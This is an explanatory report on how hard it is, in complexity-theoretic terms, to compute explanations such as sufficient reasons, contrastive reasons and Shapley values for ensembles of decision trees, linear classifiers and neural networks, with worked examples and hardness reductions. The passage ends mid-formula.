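# The computational complexity of explaining ensembles of models

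## What is an explanation of an ensemble, and when is it hard to compute?

An ensemble is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction by combining the outputs of several smaller models, called base models. Random forests and boosted trees are the best-known kinds, and both work well on tabular data, such as loan applications or patient records. An explanation of a prediction identifies which features of the input determined it, or which would have to change for the prediction to change. A person can often find an explanation by reading a single small decision tree, but explaining the combined output of a hundred trees requires a program.

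Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources any algorithm would need to solve them, can be used to study how much computation it takes to explain an ensemble. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this computation depends on the number, size and type of the base models. Most kinds of explanation can be computed efficiently for a small, fixed number of decision trees, but the task is already hard for two linear models. Understanding these results requires exact definitions of "ensemble", "explanation" and "hard".

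### Models that vote and models that add

Theoretical work usually assumes that each feature is either 0 or 1. An input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is a string of n such values, and a classifier f assigns it a class, f(x) = 1 (yes) or f(x) = 0 (no). This restriction keeps the proofs short, and Bassan and colleagues argue that their results also hold for features with several values and for real-valued features.

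A decision tree is a flowchart in which each internal node tests one feature, with one branch for the value 0 and one for the value 1, and each leaf is labeled with a class. No feature appears twice on the same path. Each input therefore follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. A linear classifier has a weight wᵢ for each feature and a constant b, and it outputs 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0.

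A random forest is a set of decision trees, each trained on a different random sub-sample of the data so that their errors partly cancel. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, builds 100 trees by default. Boosted trees are trained one after another, each reducing the error left by the sum of the earlier ones. Their leaves hold real numbers instead of classes, even for classification. XGBoost's manual page *Introduction to Boosted Trees* nonetheless treats forests and boosted trees as the same model trained in two ways. That view suits this report because an explanation concerns the finished model, not how it was trained.

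What matters is the rule by which the finished model combines its k base models f₁, …, f_k. Under a majority vote,

f(x) = 1 if at least ⌈k/2⌉ of the values f₁(x), …, f_k(x) are 1, and f(x) = 0 otherwise,

where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. With three base models a yes needs two votes. With four it also needs two, so a tie counts as a yes. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, require ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 votes for either class, which is always more than half; the two rules differ only on ties, and with an odd number of base models there are none.

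A weighted vote gives each base model i a weight αᵢ:

f(x) = 1 exactly when α₁f₁(x) + … + α_k f_k(x) ≥ 0.

Bassan and colleagues write the weighted vote in this form, so it matters how the base models' outputs are coded. If the base models output 0 or 1 and all weights are positive, the sum never falls below zero and the ensemble outputs 1 on every input. If they output −1 or +1, equal weights reproduce the majority vote exactly, including ties. Another fix is to keep 0 and 1 and add a base model that always outputs 1, with a suitable negative weight. The claim that a weighted vote is at least as hard to explain as a majority vote needs one of these fixes, and either is harmless.

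Boosted trees have no votes to count. The model adds the numbers at the leaves that the input reaches, and this sum,

F(x) = f₁(x) + … + f_k(x),

is the raw score. To get from there to a class, as scikit-learn's *Ensembles* sets out for the usual two-class case, the model passes F(x) through the function 1/(1 + e^(−F)), whose value serves as the probability of class 1. That probability reaches one half exactly where the raw score reaches 0, so choosing the likelier class comes to the same test as in a weighted vote. Many forests in use also add where the textbook version votes: according to scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods*, the library averages the trees' probabilities, whereas in the original method each tree voted for one class. Whether one explains the raw score or the class will turn out to matter a great deal for one kind of explanation, Shapley values.

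### Five questions about one prediction

The approach goes back to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), which begins with a journal that lets a program accept or reject papers. A rejected author asks why. The editor might answer that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance, that a paper of more than 10 pages in a font below 11 points is rejected whatever else it contains, or that only 1 in 20 papers that never cite the journal is accepted. All of these could be true at once, because they answer different questions about the same model f and the same input x. Complexity theory has to treat the questions separately because they differ in how hard they are to answer. Checking a proposed reason and computing Shapley values bring the number of questions to five.

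One small ensemble can serve for all of them. Take the majority vote of three trees over four features,

T₁ = x₁ ∧ x₂, T₂ = x₂ ∧ x₃, T₃ = x₁ ∨ x₄,

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Each needs only three leaves; T₁, for example, looks at x₁ and, if that is 1, at x₂. The input to explain is 1111, on which all three trees output 1.

When does this ensemble output 1 in general? If x₂ = 0, then T₁ and T₂ both fail and the vote is lost. If x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 1, then T₁ and T₃ carry it between them. If x₂ = 1 but x₁ = 0, then T₁ fails, so both other trees have to succeed, which takes x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1. Hence

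f(x) = x₂ ∧ (x₁ ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄)),

and f outputs 1 on five of the sixteen possible inputs: 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 and 0111.

Suppose now that someone proposes a set S of features as the reason for the prediction at x. S is a sufficient reason if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. In symbols, with (x_S; z_S̄) for the input that takes the features in S from x and all others from z,

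f(x_S; z_S̄) = f(x) for every z.

At the input 1111, the set {1, 2} passes this test because the formula is true whenever x₁ = x₂ = 1. The set {2, 3} fails because the input 0110 agrees with 1111 on features 2 and 3 but gets only one vote, from T₂. Many researchers, including Ordyniak and colleagues, call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation.

The set of all features is always a sufficient reason but is uninformative, so the usual goal is a minimum sufficient reason, one with as few features as possible. In this example, it is {1, 2}. No single feature is enough, because any set without feature 2 fails when x₂ = 0, and {2} alone fails on 0100. A sufficient reason is called subset-minimal if dropping any of its features breaks it. This is a weaker condition than being minimum. For example, {2, 3, 4} is subset-minimal but has three features where two would do. A simple program that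 starts with all four features and tries to discard them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 ends with this set. It discards feature 1 because the other three are still sufficient, and then it can't discard any more. Finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason often takes much less computation than finding a minimum one.

A contrastive reason is a set S of features such that changing only features in S can change the prediction. The smallest one at 1111 is {2}, since setting x₂ = 0 changes the result of the vote. Changing only x₁ does not change the prediction, but {1, 3} and {1, 4} are both contrastive reasons. A set S is sufficient exactly when the features outside S do not form a contrastive reason. Thus {1, 2} is sufficient because no change to features 3 and 4 can change the prediction.

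A set of features S is either sufficient or not, while the completion share measures sufficiency by degree. It is the fraction of all settings of the remaining features that keep the prediction when the features in S are held at their values in x. In the example, the share is 5/16 when no features are fixed. Fixing x₂ = 1 doubles it to 5/8, and fixing x₁ = 1 as well raises it to 1, which means {1, 2} is sufficient.

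Shapley values divide the credit for the prediction among the features. The idea is to reveal the features of x one at a time, note how far each one moves the expected output, and average over all orders in which the revealing could happen. For feature i the formula is

φᵢ(f, x) = Σ over all S ⊆ {1, …, n} without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

Here v(S) is the expected output of f when the features in S have their values from x and chance decides the others, and the factor in square brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The theory usually assumes independent features: each feature j equals 1 with some probability p(j), whatever the others do. Practical tools such as KernelSHAP make the same assumption. If every p(j) is 1/2, the distribution is uniform, and v(S) at an input with f(x) = 1 is simply the completion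 share of S. For feature 2 at the input 1111, the formula then has eight terms:

| Features revealed before x₂ | Fraction of orders | Share before → after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 5/16 → 5/8 | 5/16 |
| {1} | 1/12 | 1/2 → 1 | 1/2 |
| {3} | 1/12 | 3/8 → 3/4 | 3/8 |
| {4} | 1/12 | 3/8 → 3/4 | 3/8 |
| {1, 3} | 1/12 | 1/2 → 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 4} | 1/12 | 1/2 → 1 | 1/2 |
| {3, 4} | 1/12 | 1/2 → 1 | 1/2 |
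| {1, 3, 4} | 1/4 | 1/2 → 1 | 1/2 |

Multiplying each rise by its fraction and adding the results gives 83/192. The same calculation gives 27/192 for feature 1 and 11/192 each for features 3 and 4. The four values add up to 132/192, or 11/16, which is the difference between the actual output, 1, and the average output, 5/16. The values always add up to this difference. The minimum sufficient reason leaves out features 3 and 4, but here they get a little credit because in some orders they come before feature 1 and raise the probability that the output is 1.

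### Problems by kind: P, NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P

With four features, one can list all sixteen inputs. With 100 features, checking by enumeration whether ten of them form a sufficient reason means going through 2⁹⁰ completions, which would take about 39 billion years at a billion per second. Complexity theorists study whether any algorithm can do fundamentally better than enumeration. They usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. The input here includes the full description of every base model. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time.

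For a single decision tree, four of the five questions are easy in this sense, including the following three. An algorithm can check whether a set S is sufficient by removing every branch that contradicts the fixed values; S is sufficient exactly if all the remaining leaves have the same class. To find the smallest contrastive reason, it counts, for each leaf of the other class, the features on the leaf's path whose values differ from x, and takes the lowest count. To compute a completion share, it adds up the fractions of completions that reach leaves with the right class, where a leaf with j unfixed features on its path receives 1/2^j of the completions. With nothing fixed in T₃, the leaf at x₁ = 1 receives 1/2 and the leaf at x₁ = 0, x₄ = 1 receives 1/4, so the share is 3/4.

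Such answers for the separate trees do not determine the answer for the ensemble. T₁, T₂ and T₃ output 1 on 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 of all inputs. If they used separate features, their outputs would be independent and the majority would output 1 on 11/32 of inputs. The true share is 10/32, because the trees have features in common (x₂ in T₁ and T₂, x₁ in T₁ and T₃) and their outputs are therefore correlated. The discrepancy matters little with four features, but keeping track of such overlaps is what makes the problem hard for a forest of 100 trees over 100 features.

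Consider the smallest contrastive reason for an ensemble, put as a yes-or-no question: is there a contrastive reason with at most d features? If the answer is yes, there is a short proof of it, namely the changed input. Anyone can count the changes and run the ensemble once. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs that one can check in polynomial time, and finding such a proof may be far harder than checking it. (Asking the question for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on yields the size of the smallest reason after at most n rounds, so nothing is lost by the yes-or-no form.)

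When checking whether a set is a sufficient reason, a no-answer has a short proof. For example, the single input 0110 shows that {2, 3} is not sufficient. Proving that a set is sufficient seems to require a statement about all completions at once. Problems whose no-answers have quickly checkable proofs form the class coNP.

Finding a minimum sufficient reason involves both a search and a hard check. The problem is to decide whether there is a set S of at most d features such that every completion of S keeps the prediction, and even checking a given S is a coNP problem. Problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP and which researchers believe to be harder than either.

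A completion share is the number of completions that keep the prediction, divided by 2^(n−|S|). Computing that number is a problem in #P, the class of problems where the task is to count valid proofs rather than only decide whether one exists, as in NP.

Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions, which are polynomial-time procedures that turn any instance of problem A into instances of problem B, so that a fast algorithm for B would also yield a fast one for A. Some of the five questions reduce easily to others. A set is a sufficient reason exactly when its completion share is 1, so computing shares is at least as hard as checking reasons. Shapley values can in turn be used to compute shares, because f(x) minus the sum of all n values equals v with nothing revealed. In the example this is 1 − 132/192 = 60/192 = 5/16, the fraction of inputs on which the ensemble outputs 1. A fast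 method for computing the Shapley values of an ensemble's class would therefore also give a fast way to count the inputs that the ensemble accepts.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. The other classes have hard and complete problems in the same sense. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would put every problem in NP into P. Few researchers expect this, but nobody has ruled it out.

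Showing that the five questions belong to these classes is easier than showing that they are no simpler. Bassan and colleagues report that, for ensembles of either decision trees or linear classifiers, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, finding the smallest contrastive reason is NP-complete, finding a minimum sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and computing a completion share is #P-complete. Computing Shapley values is #P-hard. (For majority votes of trees, the first two results come from an earlier version of the work by Ordyniak and colleagues.) These results concern the worst case over ensembles of any size.

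### When one number stays small

A real ensemble might have thousands of features but very few trees, or many trees with only a few leaves each. Parameterized complexity takes such limits into account by measuring how the running time depends on a chosen number k, called the parameter, separately from the input size n. For ensembles, the natural parameters are the number of base models and the size of the largest one.

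Two textbook graph problems, which Barceló and colleagues also use, show that NP-complete problems can differ considerably in difficulty when a parameter k is small. The first is to decide whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most k nodes, meaning a set of nodes that touches every edge. The second is to decide whether a graph has a clique of k nodes, meaning a set of nodes that are all joined to one another.

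To look for a vertex cover of k nodes, an algorithm can pick any edge that the chosen nodes do not yet touch. One of the edge's two ends has to go into the cover, so the algorithm tries both and repeats. It can choose at most k nodes, so there are at most 2^k branches, each taking time roughly proportional to n. For the clique, the obvious method checks every group of k nodes, and there are about n^k such groups. At n = 1,000 and k = 10, the first method takes about a million steps and the second roughly 10³⁰.

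Both running times are polynomial once k is fixed, but in n^k the exponent grows with k. Problems solvable in time n^g(k), for some function g, form the class XP. Problems solvable in time g(k) times a fixed power of n are fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. In an FPT algorithm, g(k) may be enormous, but it only multiplies the running time and does not change the exponent of n.

Nobody has found an FPT algorithm for the clique problem, and the field assumes that none exists. A problem is W[1]-hard if finding a clique of size k reduces to it with a new parameter that depends only on k. Without that condition, the new parameter could grow with the size of the graph, and the reduction would not show that the problem is hard in this sense. W[1]-hardness is strong evidence that the exponent in the running time must grow with the parameter, just as NP-hardness is strong evidence that a problem has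 no polynomial-time algorithm.

Some problems are even harder, remaining NP-hard when the parameter is fixed at some constant. For example, colouring a graph so that neighbours always differ is NP-hard with three colours, where the parameter is the number of colours. If P ≠ NP, such a problem is not even in XP, so keeping the parameter small is not enough to make it tractable.

### Comparing classes of models by the cost of explaining them

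People who work with machine learning commonly say that trees and linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Barceló and colleagues wanted a version of this claim that one could prove or refute, and this is where the approach begins. Write Q for one of the questions above, such as finding a minimum sufficient reason, and Q(C) for the problem of answering it for models from a class C. By their definition, a class C₁ is strictly more c-interpretable than a class C₂ with respect to Q if

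- Q(C₁) belongs to a complexity class K₁,
- Q(C₂) is hard for a complexity class K₂, and
- K₁ is strictly contained in K₂.

The "c" stands for complexity, though later papers use the term "computational interpretability". Proving the strict containment requires assumptions such as P ≠ NP. People may not understand a model just because its explanations take little computation, and the four authors say they do not offer their notion as the right one.

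Their results for single models were these:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest contrastive reason | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Completion share | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Trees are strictly more c-interpretable than neural networks on every row, and so are linear classifiers on every row but the last. This largely agrees with the common opinion. However, neither trees nor linear classifiers are more c-interpretable than the other overall, because of how the two kinds of model work.

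In a linear classifier, each feature raises or lowers the sum by a fixed amount. Take the classifier that outputs 1 when 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 4 ≥ 0, at the input 111. The features support the outcome with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and fixing them in that order until the outcome is guaranteed gives a minimum sufficient reason. With only x₁ fixed, the sum can still drop to −1. With x₁ and x₂ fixed, it cannot fall below 1, so {1, 2} is a minimum sufficient reason. A tree has no such ranking, since the importance of a feature depends on which branch the input is on, and the problem becomes NP-complete. Counting the inputs that produce a given outcome is easier for a tree, because its leaves divide the inputs into separate groups whose sizes can be added. For a linear classifier, this requires counting the combinations of weights that reach a threshold, which is #P-complete when the weights may have many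 digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, dynamic programming can count the combinations quickly.

The 2020 paper also used parameterized complexity, because the ordinary classes do not separate shallow neural networks from deep ones. If an assumption similar to the ones above holds, finding the smallest contrastive reason for networks whose weights have few digits is strictly easier with 6 layers than with 36.

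Since then, Ordyniak and colleagues have analyzed 2,304 combinations of model class, explanation type and parameter. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) applies the same definition to models whose raw score is a sum of functions, each of a single feature. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) extends the analysis to explanations that hold only with a given probability or that cover the whole input space. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents a query language in which a user states the explanation wanted and a solver for logical formulas searches for it.

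The most useful comparison for an ensemble is with its own base models. Checking a sufficient reason is in P for one decision tree but coNP-complete for a forest of trees that vote, so under the definition a tree is strictly more c-interpretable than a forest, provided that P ≠ NP. Computing completion shares is already #P-complete for a single linear classifier, so for that task the definition does not distinguish one classifier from an ensemble. Where an ensemble is harder to explain than its base models, the difficulty must come from the vote, since each base model is easy to explain on its own.

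## Why does voting make simple models hard to explain?

A decision tree can easily test whether x₁ and x₂ both equal 1. A majority vote over many such trees can test whether at least one of many conditions holds, with each tree testing one condition. Questions about formulas of this form are standard hard problems in complexity theory, so a fast algorithm for explaining every ensemble would also solve those problems.

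### Turning a formula into an ensemble

The construction starts from a formula that is an OR of several terms, where each term is an AND of features or negated features. An example over four features is

φ = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₄),

where ¬ means "not". Each term becomes a decision tree with a single path that leads to the output 1. T₁ outputs 1 only if x₁ = x₂ = 1, T₂ only if x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, and T₃ only if x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 1. Two more trees, T₄ and T₅, consist of one leaf each and output 1 on every input. With five trees, a majority takes three votes. T₄ and T₅ always supply two of them, so a single vote from T₁, T₂ or T₃ is enough, just as a single true term makes the formula true.

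| Input | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ | T₄ + T₅ | Votes for 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The general proof turns a formula with n terms into n one-path trees and n − 1 constant trees. That makes 2n − 1 trees, so a majority takes n votes. If some term is true, its tree raises the total to at least n. If no term is true, the total stays at n − 1. The number of trees is odd, so the tie rule doesn't matter.

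Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, introduced this construction to find out whether explanations of random forests can be computed in polynomial time, as they can for some simpler models. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, extended it to formulas that are an AND of ORs. Each OR becomes a tree, and the n − 1 constant trees output 0 instead of 1, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if all n other trees do. In the other direction, they proved that some forests have no equivalent formula of either shape whose size is polynomial in the size of the forest.

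Nothing in the argument depends on the base models being trees. Bassan and colleagues showed that it works for any base model that can test a partial assignment, meaning that it outputs 1 exactly when certain features have certain values. A linear classifier can do this. It gives weight 1 to each feature that should be 1, weight −1 to each feature that should be 0, and weight 0 to the rest, and its constant is ½ minus the number of features that should be 1. For T₂ the test becomes

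−x₁ + x₃ − ½ ≥ 0.

The left side equals ½ when x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, and is at most −½ otherwise. Replacing all five trees this way gives an ensemble of linear classifiers that computes the same formula.

Training is unlikely to produce a forest in which almost half of the trees are constant. The construction shows that, under the usual assumptions, no algorithm can explain every ensemble quickly, but it doesn't show how hard a typical trained forest is to explain.

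### Tautologies, vertex covers and counting

The set {3, 4} is a sufficient reason at the input 1111, because fixing x₃ = x₄ = 1 reduces the formula φ to (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, which is true for every choice of x₁ and x₂. Looking at the trees one at a time would not reveal this. On the four completions, shown in the first four rows of the table, T₁ outputs 0 three times, and T₂ and T₃ output 0 twice each. The prediction stays the same only because at least one of the three trees outputs 1 on every completion.

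A formula that is true on every input is a tautology. An OR of ANDs is a tautology exactly when its negation, which is an AND of ORs, has no solution. Deciding whether an AND of ORs has a solution is NP-complete, so deciding whether an OR of ANDs is a tautology is coNP-complete. To reduce this problem to checking a sufficient reason, one picks an input x that makes some term of the formula true and builds the ensemble. The empty set is then a sufficient reason at x exactly when the formula is a tautology. Checking a sufficient reason is also in coNP, so it is coNP-complete. Audemard and colleagues proved this for random forests, and Bassan and colleagues extended the proof to the other base models and to weighted votes.

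Izza and Marques-Silva studied the slightly different question of whether a given set of features is a subset-minimal sufficient reason. The answer is yes if the set is sufficient, which is a coNP question, and if removing any single feature would make it insufficient, which is an NP question. They proved the problem complete for D^P, the class of problems that combine one NP question and one coNP question in this way.

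Audemard and colleagues also studied explanations that treat the trees separately. They define a majoritary reason as a set of features that guarantees that each tree in some fixed majority votes for the prediction, and that loses this property if any feature is dropped. A greedy algorithm can find one in polynomial time. Every majoritary reason is sufficient, but it may contain many features that the prediction doesn't need. For example, suppose an ensemble has three trees. One outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd, another outputs 1 when it is even, and the third always outputs 1. This ensemble outputs 1 on every input, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. But the only majoritary reason contains all n features, because guaranteeing the vote of either parity tree requires knowing every feature. Explaining an ensemble is hard because different trees can make up the majority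 on different completions.

The smallest contrastive reason is hard for a similar reason, and here the reduction starts from vertex cover. Take a graph with nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 and edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and let xᵢ = 1 mean that node i is in the cover. The formula

(¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄)

is true when some edge has neither end in the cover. At the input 0000 the ensemble for this formula outputs 1. Changing some features to 1 changes the prediction exactly when the corresponding nodes touch every edge. Nodes 2 and 3 do so and no single node does, so the smallest contrastive reason has two features. The same translation works for any graph, and finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard when the cover may be large. Barceló and colleagues used this reduction, with the formula negated, for neural networks. Ordyniak and colleagues proved NP-hardness for majority votes of trees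 in 2024, and Bassan and colleagues adapted the vertex-cover proof to ensembles in general.

Computing completion shares is a counting problem. Each term of φ is true on four of the sixteen inputs, which adds up to twelve, but the input 0011 makes two terms true and should count only once. So the ensemble accepts eleven inputs, and the completion share at 1111 with nothing fixed is 11/16. Correcting for double counting is easy with three terms, but with n terms, any of the 2ⁿ groups of terms may overlap.

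Finding one solution of an OR of ANDs is easy, since any term without a contradiction provides one, but counting all the solutions is #P-complete. The number of solutions of a formula and the number of solutions of its negation add up to 2ⁿ, so counting the solutions of an OR of ANDs also gives the count for its negation, which is an AND of ORs. That count is enough to tell whether the AND of ORs is satisfiable. Computing completion shares for an ensemble is therefore #P-complete. Computing Shapley values of the ensemble's class is #P-hard, because they determine the completion share with nothing fixed, although Shapley values of the raw score can be much easier to compute. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, by a longer proof that uses the same construction.

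### One model against an ensemble

Bassan and colleagues compare single models and ensembles on all five questions:

| Question | One decision tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear classifier | Ensemble of linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest contrastive reason | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
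| Completion share | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values of the class | polynomial time | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Voting turns an easy problem into a hard one in four of the five rows for trees. The exception is the minimum sufficient reason, which is already NP-complete for a single tree, so replacing the forest with one tree would not allow a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Voting still makes this problem harder if Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP.

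Even for a single tree, it is also hard to find a variant of the sufficient reason that requires only that the completion share stay above some threshold, such as 90 percent. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues cite a 2022 result that finding a subset-minimal set of this kind is NP-hard for one decision tree, whereas an ordinary subset-minimal sufficient reason can be found in polynomial time. One difficulty is that fixing more features can lower the share. For φ at 1111, fixing x₃ gives a share of 7/8, but fixing x₁ as well reduces it to 3/4, because x₁ = 1 rules out the second term. A program that drops features one at a time can therefore stop too early.

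For linear classifiers, the last two rows show no gap, but this depends on how the weights are written. A weight of one million takes 20 digits in binary but a million in unary, where a number is as long as its value. Dynamic programming counts using a table with an entry for each possible sum of weights, so it is fast when the weights are small. Its running time is polynomial for unary input but can be exponential for binary input. Barceló and colleagues used an algorithm of this kind for completion shares, and Bassan and colleagues developed one for Shapley values.

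Small weights do not make an ensemble easy to explain. The construction above uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1, and constants no larger than the number of features, so counting stays #P-hard even when the weights are written in unary. In that case, there is a complexity gap between one linear classifier and an ensemble on all five questions.

Even with binary weights, the two problems differ if an approximate answer is good enough. Barceló and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm can estimate how many inputs a linear classifier accepts, to within any chosen percentage. No efficient algorithm can do the same for an ensemble unless NP-complete problems have efficient algorithms, possibly randomized ones. This is because an ensemble can encode any AND of ORs, and even a rough estimate of this kind would show whether the formula has a solution.

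### Why neural networks show no gap

Ensembles of neural networks are no harder to explain than single networks, in the sense that both problems fall in the same complexity class. Bassan and colleagues prove this by rewriting an ensemble of k networks as one network. They place the k networks side by side, so each layer of the new network contains the corresponding layers of all the originals, and add a final layer that combines the k outputs.

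One step of their proof needs a repair. It adds up the networks' numerical outputs before these have become votes, and that can give a different result. If three networks produce 0.2, 0.3 and −4, two of them vote for 1, but the sum is negative. The new network must first convert each number z into a vote, which is 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Two neurons are enough for this. Their standard activation function is relu(a) = max(0, a), and for a sufficiently large whole number D,

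relu(Dz + 1) − relu(Dz)

is 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 when z is negative. It is enough for D to be a common denominator of all the values z can take, because a negative z is then at most −1/D. Such a D has a polynomial number of digits and can be computed from the weights. The last neuron adds the votes and outputs 1 if the total is at least k/2. The whole conversion takes polynomial time.

Bassan and colleagues call a class of models closed under ensemble construction if an algorithm can convert any ensemble of models from the class into an equivalent single model of the class in polynomial time. Any method for explaining single models in such a class can then explain ensembles too, once they are converted. In their conference slides, they describe networks and ensembles of networks as having "provably the same complexity". This refers to complexity classes. A network that combines k networks is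 still about k times as large as one of them, and it may take much longer to explain.

Trees and linear classifiers are not closed in this way. Bassan and colleagues derive this from the assumption that P ≠ NP, but small examples prove it without any assumption. One example for linear classifiers is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ equals 1. It is the OR of two terms, so three linear classifiers can compute it by majority vote. A single linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0 to accept the inputs 10 and 01, and b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 to reject 00 and 11. The first pair adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0 and the second to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which is a contradiction.

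An ensemble of trees can be easy to explain even if it has no small equivalent tree. Suppose 101 trees vote, and each outputs the value of a different feature. An equivalent single tree can output 1 only after it has seen 51 features equal to 1, and each choice of 51 features needs its own leaf, which makes about 2 × 10²⁹ leaves. Yet this ensemble is easy to explain because it is also a linear classifier that outputs 1 when the sum of the features is at least 51.

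Networks and ensembles are both hard to explain because they can express an OR of many overlapping conditions. Networks can do this without a vote, since Barceló and colleagues showed that they can simulate any logical circuit. So can decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules with a default class for inputs that no rule covers. A decision set whose rules all predict 1 and whose default is 0 is already an OR of ANDs. Ordyniak and colleagues proved that finding even a subset-minimal sufficient reason for one decision set is coNP-hard, although people often regard decision sets as especially readable. In a single decision tree, the paths to the leaves never overlap, so a program can deal with them one at a time. Voting removes that advantage because it combines many trees whose paths overlap with one another.

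### Other ways of combining the outputs

The hardness results also hold for any combination rule that can reproduce a majority vote on the ensembles used in the construction. Weighted voting can do this by using equal weights and a suitable coding of the outputs.

Explaining an ensemble is also hard when it averages its trees' probabilities, because majority voting is a special case of averaging. If every leaf gives a probability of 0 or 1, the average is at least ½ exactly when at least half of the trees output 1. Bassan and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a lemma in which the weights of a vote may depend on the input. An ordinary weighted vote has fixed weights, but the special case of majority voting is enough to prove hardness.

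In stacking, another trained model combines the outputs of the base models into a final decision. If this combining model is a linear classifier or a neural network, it can compute a majority vote, and hardness follows. The result also holds for decision trees, but it needs a different argument from the one Bassan and colleagues give. They use a majority vote here too, and a tree that computes the majority of many outputs is enormous, as the example with 101 features shows. A combining tree can instead compute the OR by checking the outputs for the n terms one after another and outputting 1 as soon as it finds a 1. This takes only n tests and no constant base models.

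Ensembles that mix trees, linear classifiers and networks are at least as hard to explain as ensembles of any one of these types, because the construction allows each term to have its own type of base model.

The upper bounds carry over to any combination rule that an algorithm can evaluate in polynomial time, because checking a changed input only requires running the ensemble. Checking a sufficient reason remains in coNP, finding the smallest contrastive reason in NP, finding a minimum sufficient reason in Σ₂ᵖ and counting completions in #P. Bassan and colleagues warn that upper bounds for stacking depend on the combining model. This dependence matters mainly for algorithms that exploit a small number of trees, because they rely on how the trees' outputs determine the final class.

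## Does it help to make each base model smaller?

The construction in the last section turns each term of a formula into one base model, so the base models are only as large as the terms. Formulas with very short terms can still be hard to analyze, so limiting the size of the base models does not make an ensemble easy to explain in the worst case. The one exception is when each tree tests only one feature, which makes three of the five questions easy.

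### Short terms are hard enough

Bassan and colleagues took the size of the largest base model as the parameter and proved that all five questions stay as hard as before even when this size is constant. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer any of them in polynomial time, even when the base models are limited to some small, fixed size.

The proof for checking a sufficient reason uses the fact that deciding whether an OR of ANDs is a tautology remains coNP-complete when each AND has only three literals (features or their negations). Each AND becomes a small tree. For example, x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃ becomes a tree with three tests and four leaves. A longer formula therefore needs more trees, but not larger ones.

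Finding the smallest contrastive reason remains hard with even smaller trees. In the vertex-cover formula, each term names the two ends of one edge, so every tree has two tests and three leaves. Counting the vertex covers of a graph is #P-complete, so with these same trees, computing completion shares is #P-complete and computing Shapley values of the class is #P-hard. Finding a minimum sufficient reason also remains as hard as in the general case, though the proof is longer.

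The result also holds for linear classifiers if their size is measured by the number of non-zero weights. A linear classifier that tests a three-literal term has three non-zero weights, however many features the ensemble has.

Bassan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from combining the models rather than from the size of each one. Limiting a forest to trees of depth three therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be easy to explain. However, the proof needs many trees. An ensemble of k trees with three tests each uses at most 3k features, so ten such trees use at most 30.

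### One feature per tree

Suppose now that each tree tests only one feature, though perhaps at several thresholds, and that the ensemble adds the trees' outputs. Trees that test the same feature can be grouped together. For example, one tree might output −2 for incomes below 20,000 and 1 otherwise, and another might output 0 for incomes below 40,000 and 2 otherwise. Together they contribute −2, 1 or 3, depending on the income bracket. Grouping all the trees in this way gives

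F(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ),

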